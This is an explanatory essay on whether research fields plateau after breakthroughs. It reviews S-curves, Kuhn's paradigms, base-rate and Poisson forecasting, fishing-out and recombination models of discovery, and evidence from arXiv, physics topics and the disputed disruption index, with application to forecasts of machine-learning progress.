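# Do research fields plateau after a breakthrough? Historical cases and the odds of the next major advance in machine learning

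## What does it mean for a research field to plateau?

A research field plateaus when its progress slows for a long time. People usually discuss plateaus in connection with breakthroughs, which are discoveries or methods that open a line of work many others then follow. Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960, and thousands of physicists and engineers went on to work on lasers. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, and most people who build such models have used it since. A breakthrough leads to exploitation, the work of extending, refining and applying it. For the laser, that meant new materials, new wavelengths and uses from surgery to reading discs.

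Many people picture the history of a research field as a staircase, with steep climbs after each breakthrough and flat stretches until the next. Whether this picture is accurate depends a good deal on how we measure progress.

### Four kinds of plateau

Papers are the easiest thing to count. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021) compares 175 fields by their preprints, which are papers posted online, often before a journal accepts them. When a field's papers decline, researchers may have run out of problems, but they may also have lost their funding or continued the same work under a newer name.

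Engineers more often use "plateau" to mean that performance has stopped improving, such as the speed of a chip or an aircraft, or an AI system's score on a benchmark (a standardised test). Benchmark scores can mislead because they have a maximum. As systems approach 100 percent, their scores level off even if they are still improving at other tasks.

Economists tend to look at research productivity, the rate of progress divided by research effort. A field can progress steadily while its productivity falls, provided it keeps adding researchers.

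Finally, a field may produce fewer new ideas. This is probably the kind of plateau people care about most, and it is the hardest to measure because someone has to judge which papers or patents contain a new idea and which only refine an old one.

These measures can differ widely. Suppose researchers discover a new material for filtering salt out of water. The best filter starts the first year at 100 litres an hour and improves by 10 litres an hour every year, always through small changes to the same material.

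| Measure | Year 1 | Year 10 | Plateau? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 400 | (effort, not progress) |
| Papers | 200 | 800 | No |
| Gain in performance, litres an hour | 10 | 10 | No |
| Gain per researcher, litres an hour | 0.1 | 0.025 | Yes |
| New filter materials | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The field looks very healthy if we count papers, but if we count new materials, it has produced no new ideas for nine years. The measured fall in research productivity also depends on the units. Productivity has fallen to a quarter of its first value if we measure gains in litres, but to less than a seventh if we measure them in percentages, because 10 litres is a 10 percent gain on 100 litres but only about 5 percent on the 190 litres reached by the start of the tenth year. Suppose that in year 11 a student discovers a second material, and the first sample filters 50 litres an hour. The plateau in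 new ideas is over, but the performance record has not changed.

### Clustering and fading

People who talk about plateaus often confuse two claims. The first is that breakthroughs cluster in time, with several arriving close together and then few for years. The second is that progress in a field slows once researchers have worked through its breakthrough. Either can be true without the other. Breakthroughs could arrive regularly every ten years, and each could still be exhausted after five. They could also cluster, perhaps because a war or a new instrument opened several fields at once, while every one of those fields kept improving for half a century.

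In *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, Ayres (1987) separated three questions that he complained economics could not properly answer: why major breakthroughs occur from time to time, why a cluster of related improvements tends to follow each one, and why the technology then ages and its progress slows. Each cluster consists of follow-up work on a single breakthrough, not several breakthroughs.

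Ayres's own explanation is that progress in a technology stops at a barrier, such as a material that is too weak, a tool that is too imprecise or a missing piece of knowledge. People work at the barrier for years, even decades. Once someone gets past it, research yields a lot at first and then less and less, until the field meets the next barrier. His example is navigation at sea. Sailors needed a clock that kept time on a rolling ship, which called for a spring-driven mechanism, and good spring steel was hard to make before Benjamin Huntsman's crucible process of the 1740s. Such examples illustrate the mechanism, but someone got past the barrier in each of them, so we can't use them to estimate how often a field stays stuck.

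### The S-curve

This cycle is usually drawn as an S-curve, in which performance grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Performance goes on the vertical axis, and research effort should go on the horizontal axis. People often plot time instead of effort, which can hide a slowdown. If a field keeps doubling its staff, performance may climb steadily each year even as each unit of effort adds less. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the S-curve to describe how research productivity within one physical design first rises, then declines as the design nears a limit, such as the power of the wind for sailing ships.

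One common mathematical version, the logistic curve, makes the gain from one more unit of effort equal to

k × P × (1 − P/L)

where P is the current performance, L is the ceiling and k sets the pace. While P is small the bracket is close to 1, and performance grows in proportion to itself. The gains are largest when P reaches half of L, and they shrink towards nothing as P approaches L.

It is hard to predict a plateau from the curve because the ceiling barely affects the early data. Suppose two technologies both start at a performance of 1 with the same k, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. By the time a technology with no ceiling would have reached 10, these two are at 9.2 and 9.9, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. By the time the unlimited technology would have reached 1,000, they are at 91 and 500. This is one good reason for the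 lecture's warning to students that the S-curve is not a magic forecasting tool.

The curve also describes only one technology, whereas a field may move through several. Researchers can start on a second design while the first is still improving, and if the second takes over early enough, the field as a whole never plateaus. The shape of the first curve doesn't determine when the second begins.

### Normal science and revolutions

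Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, gave the best-known account of quiet periods and upheavals in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that a mature science alternates between normal and revolutionary phases. In normal science, researchers share a paradigm, a set of theories, instruments, values and model solutions. They spend their time on puzzles that they have a reasonable chance of solving by familiar methods, and the stock of solutions grows.

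Kuhn called results that do not fit the paradigm anomalies, and he thought that scientists ignore them or explain them away if they can. When enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. A revolution follows if a rival paradigm replaces the old one. In Kuhn's view, a revolution differs from faster normal science because it revises what a field knows instead of adding to it, and the field may even lose some explanations it used to have.

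Kuhn's account of normal science fits the idea of a plateau only loosely. Normal science resembles exploitation, but for Kuhn it is a period of accumulation, and a field can be very productive during it. It ends when the field fails to solve puzzles that matter, not when it runs out of puzzles. Many breakthroughs are also not revolutions in Kuhn's sense. The laser, for example, overturned no accepted theory, and Einstein had described the physical process behind it in 1917.

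Kuhn also used "paradigm" more narrowly, for a single admired piece of work that suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and sets the standard for judging solutions. The laser and the Transformer fit this sense much better than the broader one.

### Base rates and chance

To estimate how likely a new breakthrough is, forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. In McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled asking a colleague during a writing project how similar teams had fared. The colleague estimated that 40 percent had failed and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. These figures were useful because they did not depend on the details of Kahneman's own plan, since the earlier teams had not known their odds either.

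Beck notes in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* that people often use "base rate" interchangeably with "reference class" and "prior probability". The reference class is a set of cases, the base rate is how often an outcome occurs in that set, and a prior probability is whatever a forecaster believes before looking at the evidence in hand, whether or not it came from a base rate. Choosing the reference class is a harder problem than defining these terms. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* points out that this choice already depends on an idea of which events are similar, and there is no clear way to judge between such ideas. The Transformer, for example, could be classed with other neural network designs, with all major advances in computing, or with the laser.

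To turn a rate of breakthroughs into a forecast, we need a model of how they arrive. The simplest is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. Suppose a field has had four breakthroughs in forty years, an average of 0.1 a year. The chance of seeing none in the next t years is then e^(−0.1t). For five years this is 61 percent, which leaves a 39 percent chance of at least one. A historian who counts only two of the four as breakthroughs would halve the rate and get a 22 percent chance of at least one in five years.

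The model is memoryless, so the 39 percent figure applies whether the last breakthrough came a month ago or twenty years ago. It also produces clusters by chance. If breakthroughs averaged one per decade, about 37 percent of decades would have none, 37 percent would have exactly one, and 26 percent would have two or more. A decade with several breakthroughs followed by one with none is therefore poor evidence that the underlying rate has fallen. Statisticians test for clustering by looking for overdispersion, meaning counts that vary more than they would in a Poisson process, but even that is only weak evidence that the clusters aren't due to chance.

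Ayres would have rejected the memoryless assumption. He thought that opportunity in a field varies enormously over time, and cited simultaneous invention as evidence. Alexander Graham Bell in Boston and Elisha Gray in Chicago filed papers for the telephone on the same day, February 14, 1876. This is good evidence that the telephone was ready to be invented, but much weaker evidence that different breakthroughs arrive in bunches, because both men invented the same thing.

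### The machine-learning terms

Machine learning produces programs, called models, that acquire their abilities from examples. Most leading models today are neural networks, in which layers of simple calculating units pass numbers to one another. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, defines as the learned numerical values inside it. Training sets these values. The model makes a prediction, the training program measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats a huge number of times. A large language model trains mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in vast amounts of text.

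Compute is computing power, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can improve a model by using more compute, more or better data, or a better algorithm, meaning the design of the network and the procedure for training it. Researchers can express algorithmic improvements in terms of compute. A new method that reaches the same performance with a quarter of the training compute has a compute-equivalent gain of four.

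Before the Transformer, the leading design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, with adjustable gates that control what the memory keeps. Each step has to wait for the one before, and the memory has to retain a fact from the start of a long passage through every later update. A Transformer language model uses a mechanism called attention, which calculates how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and takes information directly from the relevant ones. During training it can do this for all positions at once, which suits chips built for parallel calculation.

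Forecasts of AI depend on whether current methods fade and how soon others replace them. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) has four scenarios. In the one where progress stalls, existing approaches hit fundamental limits and nobody develops a significant innovation like the Transformer. In the one where progress slows, deep learning matures and researchers have already made the easy gains. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also sorts its futures by whether the rate of advance has slowed, continued or taken off. To attach odds to such scenarios, a forecaster has to estimate how likely current methods are to produce fewer advances, which is the claim about fading, and how likely a successor is to arrive in time, which depends on a base rate and on whether breakthroughs cluster. A government that wrongly expects a plateau may put off safeguards it will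 need within a few years, while a company that wrongly expects continued progress may build data centres it cannot pay for.

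## Why might discoveries run out, and why might they multiply?

A field may fade because the stock of discoveries is fixed and researchers find the easy ones first, so later ones take more effort. This is called the fishing-out hypothesis. Alternatively, each discovery may make others possible, so the stock grows. Economists, physicists and sociologists have modeled both possibilities, and their models differ on how often advances should arrive and whether they should bunch together.

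### Drawing from a fixed pool

Suppose chemists looking for a better catalyst test candidates one at a time, in random order. A candidate counts as an advance only if it is more efficient than every earlier one, which statisticians call a record. The first candidate is automatically a record. The second is a record with probability 1/2, and the hundredth with probability 1/100, because each of the first hundred is equally likely to be the best.

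The nth draw is a record with probability 1/n, so the expected number of records in n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. *Extremes and Records* (2019) derives the approximation ln n + 0.58 for large n.

| Draws | Expected records |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 |

Going from 100 tests to 1,000 adds an expected 2.3 new records. The next 2.3 take another 9,000 tests. This holds for any continuous distribution of efficiencies, as long as the tests are independent draws from it.

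The number of new records each year depends on how many candidates the chemists test. If they test 100 every year, they can expect about five records in the first year, 0.7 in the second and 0.1 in the tenth. If they double the number of tests every year, each year's tests make up about half of all the tests so far, so there is about an even chance that the best catalyst to date is among them. The chance of a new record in any year is that year's tests divided by all tests to date, a formula that appears in *Records in a changing world*. When testing grows exponentially, this ratio settles at a constant, and the chance of a record no longer depends on how long it has been since the last one, much as in a Poisson process.

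The economist Samuel Kortum used this logic to explain a puzzle. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), he pointed out that US research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In his model, researchers draw new techniques at random, and a technique earns a patent only if it beats the best existing one for the same product. The rate of new patents for each product is then

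R / S

where R is current research on that product and S is all the research anyone has ever done on it. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, derived this for any continuous distribution of techniques. If research grows by 5 percent a year, S settles at about 20 years' worth of current research, and each product gets a patent on average every 20 years. Researchers have to keep increasing their numbers just to hold that rate. If their numbers stop growing, S keeps rising, and after 20 years the rate of patenting has halved.

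The same formula can produce a burst of patents. If a breakthrough attracts new people and research on a product triples overnight, the patent rate jumps from 5 to 15 percent a year. After about 13 years it is back at 5 percent and still falling, because the total of past research has tripled too. Someone who looked only at patent counts would see a boom followed by a plateau, although the pool of possible techniques had not changed.

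### How large are the gains?

The 1/n rule gives the frequency of records but not their size, which depends on how quickly very good results become rare in the tail of the distribution. The table below gives the level that one draw in n would exceed on average, which is roughly the best result after n draws. In the Pareto case, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³. The exponential distribution has a mean of 1, the normal distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the uniform distribution runs from 0 to 1.

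| Distribution | 100 draws | 10,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 4.6 | 21.5 | 100 |
| Exponential | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Normal | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Uniform | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |

After 100 draws, the Pareto and exponential pools look the same. Each further hundredfold increase in draws multiplies the best Pareto result by 4.6 but adds only 4.6 to the best exponential result. In the uniform case, the best result is close to its upper limit, like the top of an S-curve.

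Kortum proved that only a Pareto distribution makes the average percentage gain from a patent the same however good the existing technique is. For the Pareto distribution in the table, that gain is 50 percent. His explanation of steady productivity growth depends on this constant gain. If the true distribution has a thinner tail, exponentially growing research still yields a constant flow of patents, but their average percentage gain shrinks over time.

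Speedrunners compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, which produces a long series of records under fixed rules. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, found that improvements in these records follow a power law. They applied the same model to machine-learning benchmarks, where it forecast better than assuming no improvement, and concluded that sudden large improvements were unlikely but possible.

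The weakest assumption here is that the pool never changes. It implies that with a constant number of researchers, growth eventually falls to zero. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, traces this to researchers who keep searching the same distribution however far the technology has advanced. Real researchers learn where not to look, and if we assume that the worst technique anyone would bother to try improves in step with the best, a constant staff can produce steady growth. Athletics provides some evidence that pools do shift. *On the records* (2017) summarises work by Yang, who modelled competitions in an exponentially growing population and concluded that population growth was not the main reason Olympic records fell so fast. Better training and equipment, which improve the whole distribution, probably explain much of the rest.

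A pure drawing model also can't represent breakthroughs, because a record only raises the bar for the next attempt. To represent the laser, we would have to say that Maiman opened a pool nobody had drawn from. The count of draws then restarts, and records come quickly at first, with 2.9 expected in the first ten draws and 2.3 in the next ninety. This matches the cycle Ayres described, but the model doesn't predict when someone will open the next pool.

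### The idea production function

Economists who study growth usually skip the individual draws and write an equation for the total flow of ideas. A common version, which Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, builds into a larger model, is

new ideas per year = α × R^λ × A^φ

Here R is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of ideas, and α sets the scale. λ (lambda) measures how much output rises with more researchers. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because people duplicate one another's work, a field needs four times as many researchers to double its output. φ (phi) measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. Each discovery makes the next one harder if φ is negative, an effect called fishing out, and easier if φ is positive.

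With a fixed number of researchers, building a stock of ideas ten times as large takes a hundred times as long if φ is −1, ten times as long if φ is 0, and about three times as long if φ is 0.5. If the number of researchers grows at a rate g, the stock of ideas eventually grows at λg/(1 − φ). With λ at 1 and 4 percent more researchers each year, the stock eventually grows 2 percent a year if φ is −1 and 8 percent if φ is 0.5.

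When φ is below 1, percentage growth per researcher falls as the stock of ideas grows, even if past ideas help researchers find new ones. Bloom and colleagues measured sharp declines in research productivity in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine, as Teng recounts in *Innovation through Recombination* (2025). These declines are good evidence against φ = 1, the value at which a constant number of researchers would produce exponential growth, but much weaker evidence that φ is negative.

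The equation helps separate effort from difficulty, but it describes averages, and φ lumps together everything that makes research easier or harder. It doesn't include breakthroughs, and it gives a smooth path unless effort jumps.

### Combining old ideas

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) offered a reason why ideas might multiply. He compared research to plant breeding, in which a breeder crosses existing varieties to get new ones and can then cross those as well. A field with A ideas has A(A − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the number of pairs to try grows much faster than the number of ideas.

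The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of pairs give something useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas, and the resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untried pairs. If we continue this way, rounding down, the stock of ideas goes 100, 149, 209, 316, 596, 1,871, 17,591. Growth looks ordinary for several rounds and then accelerates sharply.

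The explosion ends when people can't afford the tests. If each test costs $1 million, the whole US economy of 2020 could have paid for 21 million a year. The round that starts with 1,871 ideas needs about 1.6 million tests, but the next one needs 153 million. From then on, there are more untested pairs than people can afford to test, so progress depends on how much they spend on testing. Tsur and Zemel (2006) formalise this step in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*. In their model, a pair's chance of success depends on how much is spent researching it. As pairs multiply, spending per pair shrinks until money becomes the only real limit.

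Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) modelled technological change without deliberate research. In their model, people combine or modify existing goods, as they have for at least 200,000 years, and a very long period of slow change must eventually give way to a sudden takeoff. They offer this as an explanation of the Industrial Revolution, but one takeoff is not much of a test, since other theories predict one too. The model implies that a long quiet period needn't mean a field has run out of discoveries, because the field may have too few ingredients to combine so far.

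Whether discoveries run out depends on the share of combinations that work. The growth Weitzman describes can stop if ideas get steadily harder to combine, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Klein (2015), in *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress*, quotes patent researchers who found that new technological building blocks have become much rarer while new combinations of old blocks keep coming. But Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, found that US patents had made fewer novel connections between technologies since the 1950s, and argued that inventors can exhaust the combinations too unless someone introduces new kinds of connection.

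Drugs allow a cleaner measurement, because chemists can list the functional groups, or standard chemical parts, in each molecule. Teng did this for patented anti-allergic drugs and found that between 1990 and 2010, 79 percent were new combinations of known parts, while 13 percent contained a part that no earlier drug in the data had used. The drugs with new parts were more valuable on average, judging by share prices and later citations. In Teng's model of the industry, banning recombination cuts growth by 80 percent in the short run and to zero in the long run. The long-run figure depends heavily on the assumption that new parts become ever harder to find, and anti-allergic drugs may not be typical of research in general.

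Jones combined Weitzman's mechanism with Kortum's. He treated ideas as recipes that include or omit each of N ingredients, which gives 2^N possible recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and twenty make more than a million. If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, the best result grows in line with the logarithm of the number of recipes tried, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N. So if the number of ingredients grows by 2 percent a year, the best recipe eventually improves by 2 percent a year too, without Kortum's Pareto assumption.

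Nobody can try all 2^N recipes, since 266 ingredients already give about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Jones replied to this objection that people discard most bad combinations without effort, much as a chess grandmaster ignores most legal moves. How far people can narrow the search this way is an open question. If researchers had to spend resources on every combination, progress in Jones's version would slow, because the number of tests needed for each improvement grows faster than exponentially, while resources grow exponentially at best.

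### One novelty leads to another

A discovery can create opportunities by giving people new ideas to combine, and perhaps in other ways. A group of physicists and mathematicians modelled these opportunities directly, starting from the "adjacent possible", a term the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced in 1996. According to *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023), he meant the molecules that do not yet exist but are one reaction away from those that do. The idea also applies to technology. For example, nobody could build a video-sharing website while home internet connections ran at 14.4 kilobits a second.

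*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) models how one novelty leads to others, using an urn of coloured balls in which each colour is something a person might do or think of. Suppose someone draws a blue ball for the first time. She puts it back with four extra blue balls, because people repeat what they have done before. She also adds three balls in colours the urn has never held, because the novelty has opened new options. If she draws blue again later, she adds four more blue balls but no new colours.

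In the paper's notation, ρ (rho) is the number of extra copies and ν (nu) + 1 is the number of new colours, so here ρ is 4 and ν is 2. When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours seen in N draws grows as N^(ν/ρ), which here is the square root of N, so a hundred times as many draws gives ten times as many novelties. When ν is larger than ρ, novelties grow in proportion to the number of draws. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes an older urn without triggering, in which novelties grow only as the logarithm of N, as records from a fixed pool do.

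Triggering alone therefore doesn't prevent a field from slowing down. When ρ is high, meaning that people mostly repeat and refine what they already have, novelties become rarer even though each one makes others possible. The decline is slower than in a fixed pool.

The simple urn doesn't explain bursts either, so Tria and colleagues added topics. Balls that enter the urn together share a topic, and the next draw is more likely to come from the current topic or one directly connected to it. This version reproduced the clustering they had found in four datasets, covering words in texts, songs on an online music service, edits to Wikipedia pages and tags on websites. In each dataset, events on the same topic were closer together than in a randomly shuffled copy of the sequence.

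The comparison with shuffled data is useful because it shows what chance alone would produce. But a novelty in these data can be as small as one person hearing an old song for the first time, and the measure of clustering includes repeat listens as well as first ones. The results show that people's attention stays on a topic for a while, but they are much weaker evidence that one scientific breakthrough sets off another.

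### Replacing old ideas

Some researchers think a breakthrough replaces an existing idea by doing the same job better, rather than by combining ideas. Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?*, pointed out that nobody improves lighting by combining a candle with a light bulb, because the bulb replaces the candle. A microwave oven with a built-in television is a new combination, but it's unlikely to replace either appliance.

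They tested this with the disruption index, which runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, and low if they cite both. The 1953 paper on the double helix scores 0.96, and the 2001 draft of the human genome scores slightly below zero. The team paired disruptive papers with the most influential work each one cited, and 48 percent of the pairs were in the same research field, 24 times the share expected by chance. A larger analysis, Li, Lin and Wu's *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (2025), covered 49 million works from 1960 to 2024 and found that papers with more unusual combinations of references tended to be less disruptive. The pattern held across fields, periods and team sizes, and papers whose references broadened between preprint and publication also became less disruptive.

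Some of this correlation may come from the index itself. A paper that cites work from several fields gives later authors more chances to cite one of its sources, which lowers its score regardless of what it contributed. Adding references during revision has the same effect. The pairs from the same field are better evidence, but they show only that disruptive papers often compete with closely related work.

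The combination and displacement views probably conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about where an idea comes from and the second is about what happens to its rival. Google's researchers built the Transformer largely from existing parts, including attention, and it then displaced the LSTM. Displacement also fits Kortum's model quite well, since each new record in the model makes the previous best technique obsolete. But the displacement view does challenge the hope that a larger stock of ideas will by itself bring more breakthroughs. If a field can have only a few dominant ideas at a time, many new combinations may appear without replacing any of them.

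### Telling the mechanisms apart

The following comparisons would help most, provided we know how much effort went into the research.

| Evidence | Fixed pool | Discoveries that create opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers stop increasing their numbers | New records fall off in proportion to 1/time | New ideas fall off more slowly, or not at all |
| Researchers increase their numbers steadily | Constant flow of valuable ideas | Rising flow of valuable ideas |
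| Timing of advances, after allowing for effort | No more clustering than chance | Related advances bunch together |

Jones tried the comparison in the middle row. US inventors received around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which looks like a fixed pool, but in 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. He reads the rise as support for combination. He acknowledges that changes in patent law may account for part of it, and his model isn't the only one in which ideas multiply. A field whose funding stayed flat for decades would be a cleaner test, because a growing workforce can keep up the rate of discovery whether the pool is fixed or expanding.

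Clustering is harder to interpret, because when a discovery attracts thousands of newcomers, advances will bunch together even if they all come from a fixed pool. To show that some advances triggered others, we would need evidence that they bunch more than the rise in effort explains and that the later ones use the earlier ones. To detect displacement, we would look at whether people abandon the older method for the same tasks or keep using it alongside the new one, as they should if the new one only adds to the field.

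## Do publications in a field rise and then fall?

If researchers gradually use up a breakthrough, they should eventually write less about it. In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Chakresh Singh and colleagues used 1.45 million articles that researchers had posted by 2018 on arXiv, a website for sharing papers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Authors label each article with subject tags from a fixed list, and the team treated each of 175 tags as a field. The total number of articles doubled about every six years, so the team tracked each field's share of the year's articles instead of its number of articles. The shares tended to follow a lopsided hump called a Gumbel curve:

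G(t) = (1/β) × e^(−z) × e^(−e^(−z)), where z = (t − α)/β

Here t is the number of years since the field's first article, α is the time of the peak, and β sets the width of the hump. Long before the peak, z is very negative, so e^(−z) is huge and the last factor is close to zero. As z rises, the last factor climbs quickly towards 1, raising the share. Well after the peak, the last factor is close to 1, so the share shrinks with e^(−z), by a roughly constant percentage each year. With a β of five years, the share is 1 percent of its peak value ten years before the peak, 49 percent five years before, 69 percent five years after and 32 percent ten years after.

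The curve fit 66 of the 72 fields that the team analysed. The test was lenient because a field passed if its data were statistically hard to tell apart from a curve already adjusted to match them. The bigger problem is how the team narrowed 175 fields to 72. It kept only fields with at least ten years of activity and a single peak at least three years from either end of the data. The timing condition excludes fields whose share was still growing in 2018, and the single-peak condition excludes fields that faded and then recovered. Those fields would count against a general pattern of rise and fall, so the study can't show that all fields fade.

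A field's share can also fall without its number of papers falling. The whole site grew by about 12 percent a year, so the number of papers in a field eventually falls only if β is below about eight and a half years. If β is ten years, the share eventually falls by about 10 percent a year while the number of papers keeps growing slowly. Singh and colleagues give materials science as an example of a field with a wide hump, and its number of papers may well have kept increasing after its share peaked. A field can also lose share because other disciplines start using the site.

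Early articles in a field had two authors on average, and the latest had 4.5. Articles received the most citations during a field's growth, before its peak. This fits the idea that a few early works open a field and later ones extend it. But teams grew throughout science in these decades, and the study doesn't fully separate the effect of a field's age from that of the calendar date.

### Narrower topics in physics

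A tag such as materials science covers a huge range of work, and researchers are more likely to exhaust something narrower. Attaccalite and Barland (2012), in *Trends in condensed matter physics*, searched abstracts from 1950 to 2011 for keywords on topics in the physics of solids and liquids, and calculated each topic's share of all physics papers. Their model is the logistic curve with a ceiling that sinks as people work:

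dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K) and dK/dt = −sP

P is the share of physicists working on the topic, K is the share it can support, r is how fast newcomers arrive, and s is how fast their work uses up the topic. P rises quickly and then decays slowly. K falls partly because the good experiments run out, as in the fishing-out hypothesis, and partly because old topics attract fewer grants. We can't separate these two causes using the curve.

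Attaccalite and Barland fitted a simplified version to 28 topics. For topics that peaked before 1995, the share took about 25 years on average to fall to roughly a third of its level. For later topics it took about 10 years, but that estimate is based only on the beginning of the decline. Physics as a whole was growing by about 4 percent a year, so a topic whose share shrank at the slower rate still had a fairly steady number of papers. The share of papers on fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules, fell by about 3 percent a year after the early 1990s, so the number of papers still rose by about 1 percent a year. By the same calculation, 11 of the 28 topics were still gaining papers while they lost share.

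Silicon, transistors and lasers did not fit the model at all. The number of papers on them, and on density functional theory (a method for calculating how electrons behave), grew at least as fast as physics as a whole. Attaccalite and Barland concluded that topics with few applications fade, while topics that matter to industry or basic research do not. This is plausible, but they chose the topics themselves and drew the distinction after seeing the curves. A keyword search also picks up papers that use a laser as an instrument, and these can multiply even if nobody is improving lasers any more.

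The timing also depends on how a field is defined. Coccia (2019), in *How do scientific disciplines evolve in applied sciences?*, put the average growth phase of the fields that support experimental physics at about 80 years, whereas research on fullerenes peaked within a few years.

### Large fields and their old papers

A field can publish more papers every year even after its researchers stop changing their minds about which ones matter. For *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They suspected that overloaded readers in a large field fall back on famous papers, and that new ideas arrive too fast for any one to gather attention.

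Their main evidence is the yearly list of a field's 50 most-cited papers. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next is about 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000, so the order changes much less in the larger field. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers receive about as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 percent receive about 17 percent fewer. Two of the ten largest fields are branches of computer science, one of them artificial intelligence.

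Large fields are usually old fields, so age might explain some of this. Chu and Evans compared the two effects in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* and found that a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. That is well under half of the raw difference between small and large fields, so size seems to matter, but less than the headline figures suggest. A stable list is also ambiguous. Researchers may keep citing an old paper because they are stuck, or because it describes a method everyone still uses.

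### The disruption index

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and measured disruption with the CD index (for consolidation and disruption), which Li and colleagues also used to compare disruptive papers with their rivals. The finding came up in Congressional hearings and White House speeches, according to an August 2026 article in The Economist about the dispute over it.

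Suppose chemists publish a new way to grow crystals and cite three older papers. To score it, we collect every paper from the next five years that cites the new paper, any of its three references, or both, and sort them into groups:

- F papers cite the new paper and none of its references. There are six.
- B papers cite both the new paper and at least one reference. There are two.
- R papers cite at least one reference but not the new paper. There are two.

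The index is (F − B) / (F + B + R), which here is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. The score depends heavily on the reference list, as we can see by changing only that:

| The same paper | F | B | R | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| With one more reference, to a famous paper that 90 others cite | 6 | 2 | 92 | 0.04 |
| With its references missing from the database | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

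### Missing references

The best-known criticism is based on the last row of the table. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that the original analysis included 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with the maximum score of 1. A fault in the plotting software had left them out of the charts, but they still counted in the averages. The original paper data came from Web of Science, a commercial database, so the team used SciSciNet, a free one, to find out where the scores came from. In SciSciNet, 97 percent of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. The team found references in 93 of the 100 such papers it opened, and in 98 of 100 patents. Records with missing references are more common for older work, so the average score falls as record-keeping improves. Without the papers and patents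 that scored 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that SciSciNet was the faulty database. It holds about three times as many items without references as Web of Science, partly because it includes editorials, obituaries and books. Web of Science contained 48 of the 100 papers that Holst's team opened, and had references for 45 of those. A regression on the original data that allows for papers without references still showed disruptiveness falling by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

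The reply weakens the evidence from the sampled papers, but removing the top scorers also flattened most of the decline in Web of Science. Removing them does exclude some real breakthroughs that cited nothing, though. *Nature* published the critique in August 2026 under a milder title, in which artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. VUB (2026), Holst's university in Brussels, still maintained that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but Vincent Ginis, who led the work, added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. Missing references probably account for a good part of the original decline, and a smaller decline remains unexplained.

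### Longer reference lists

The remaining fall may come from citation inflation (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*). An average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Longer lists add papers to R, as in the middle row of the table, and push scores towards zero whatever the papers contain. In the team's simulated citation networks, the average score fell as reference lists grew and began to rise when the team held their length fixed.

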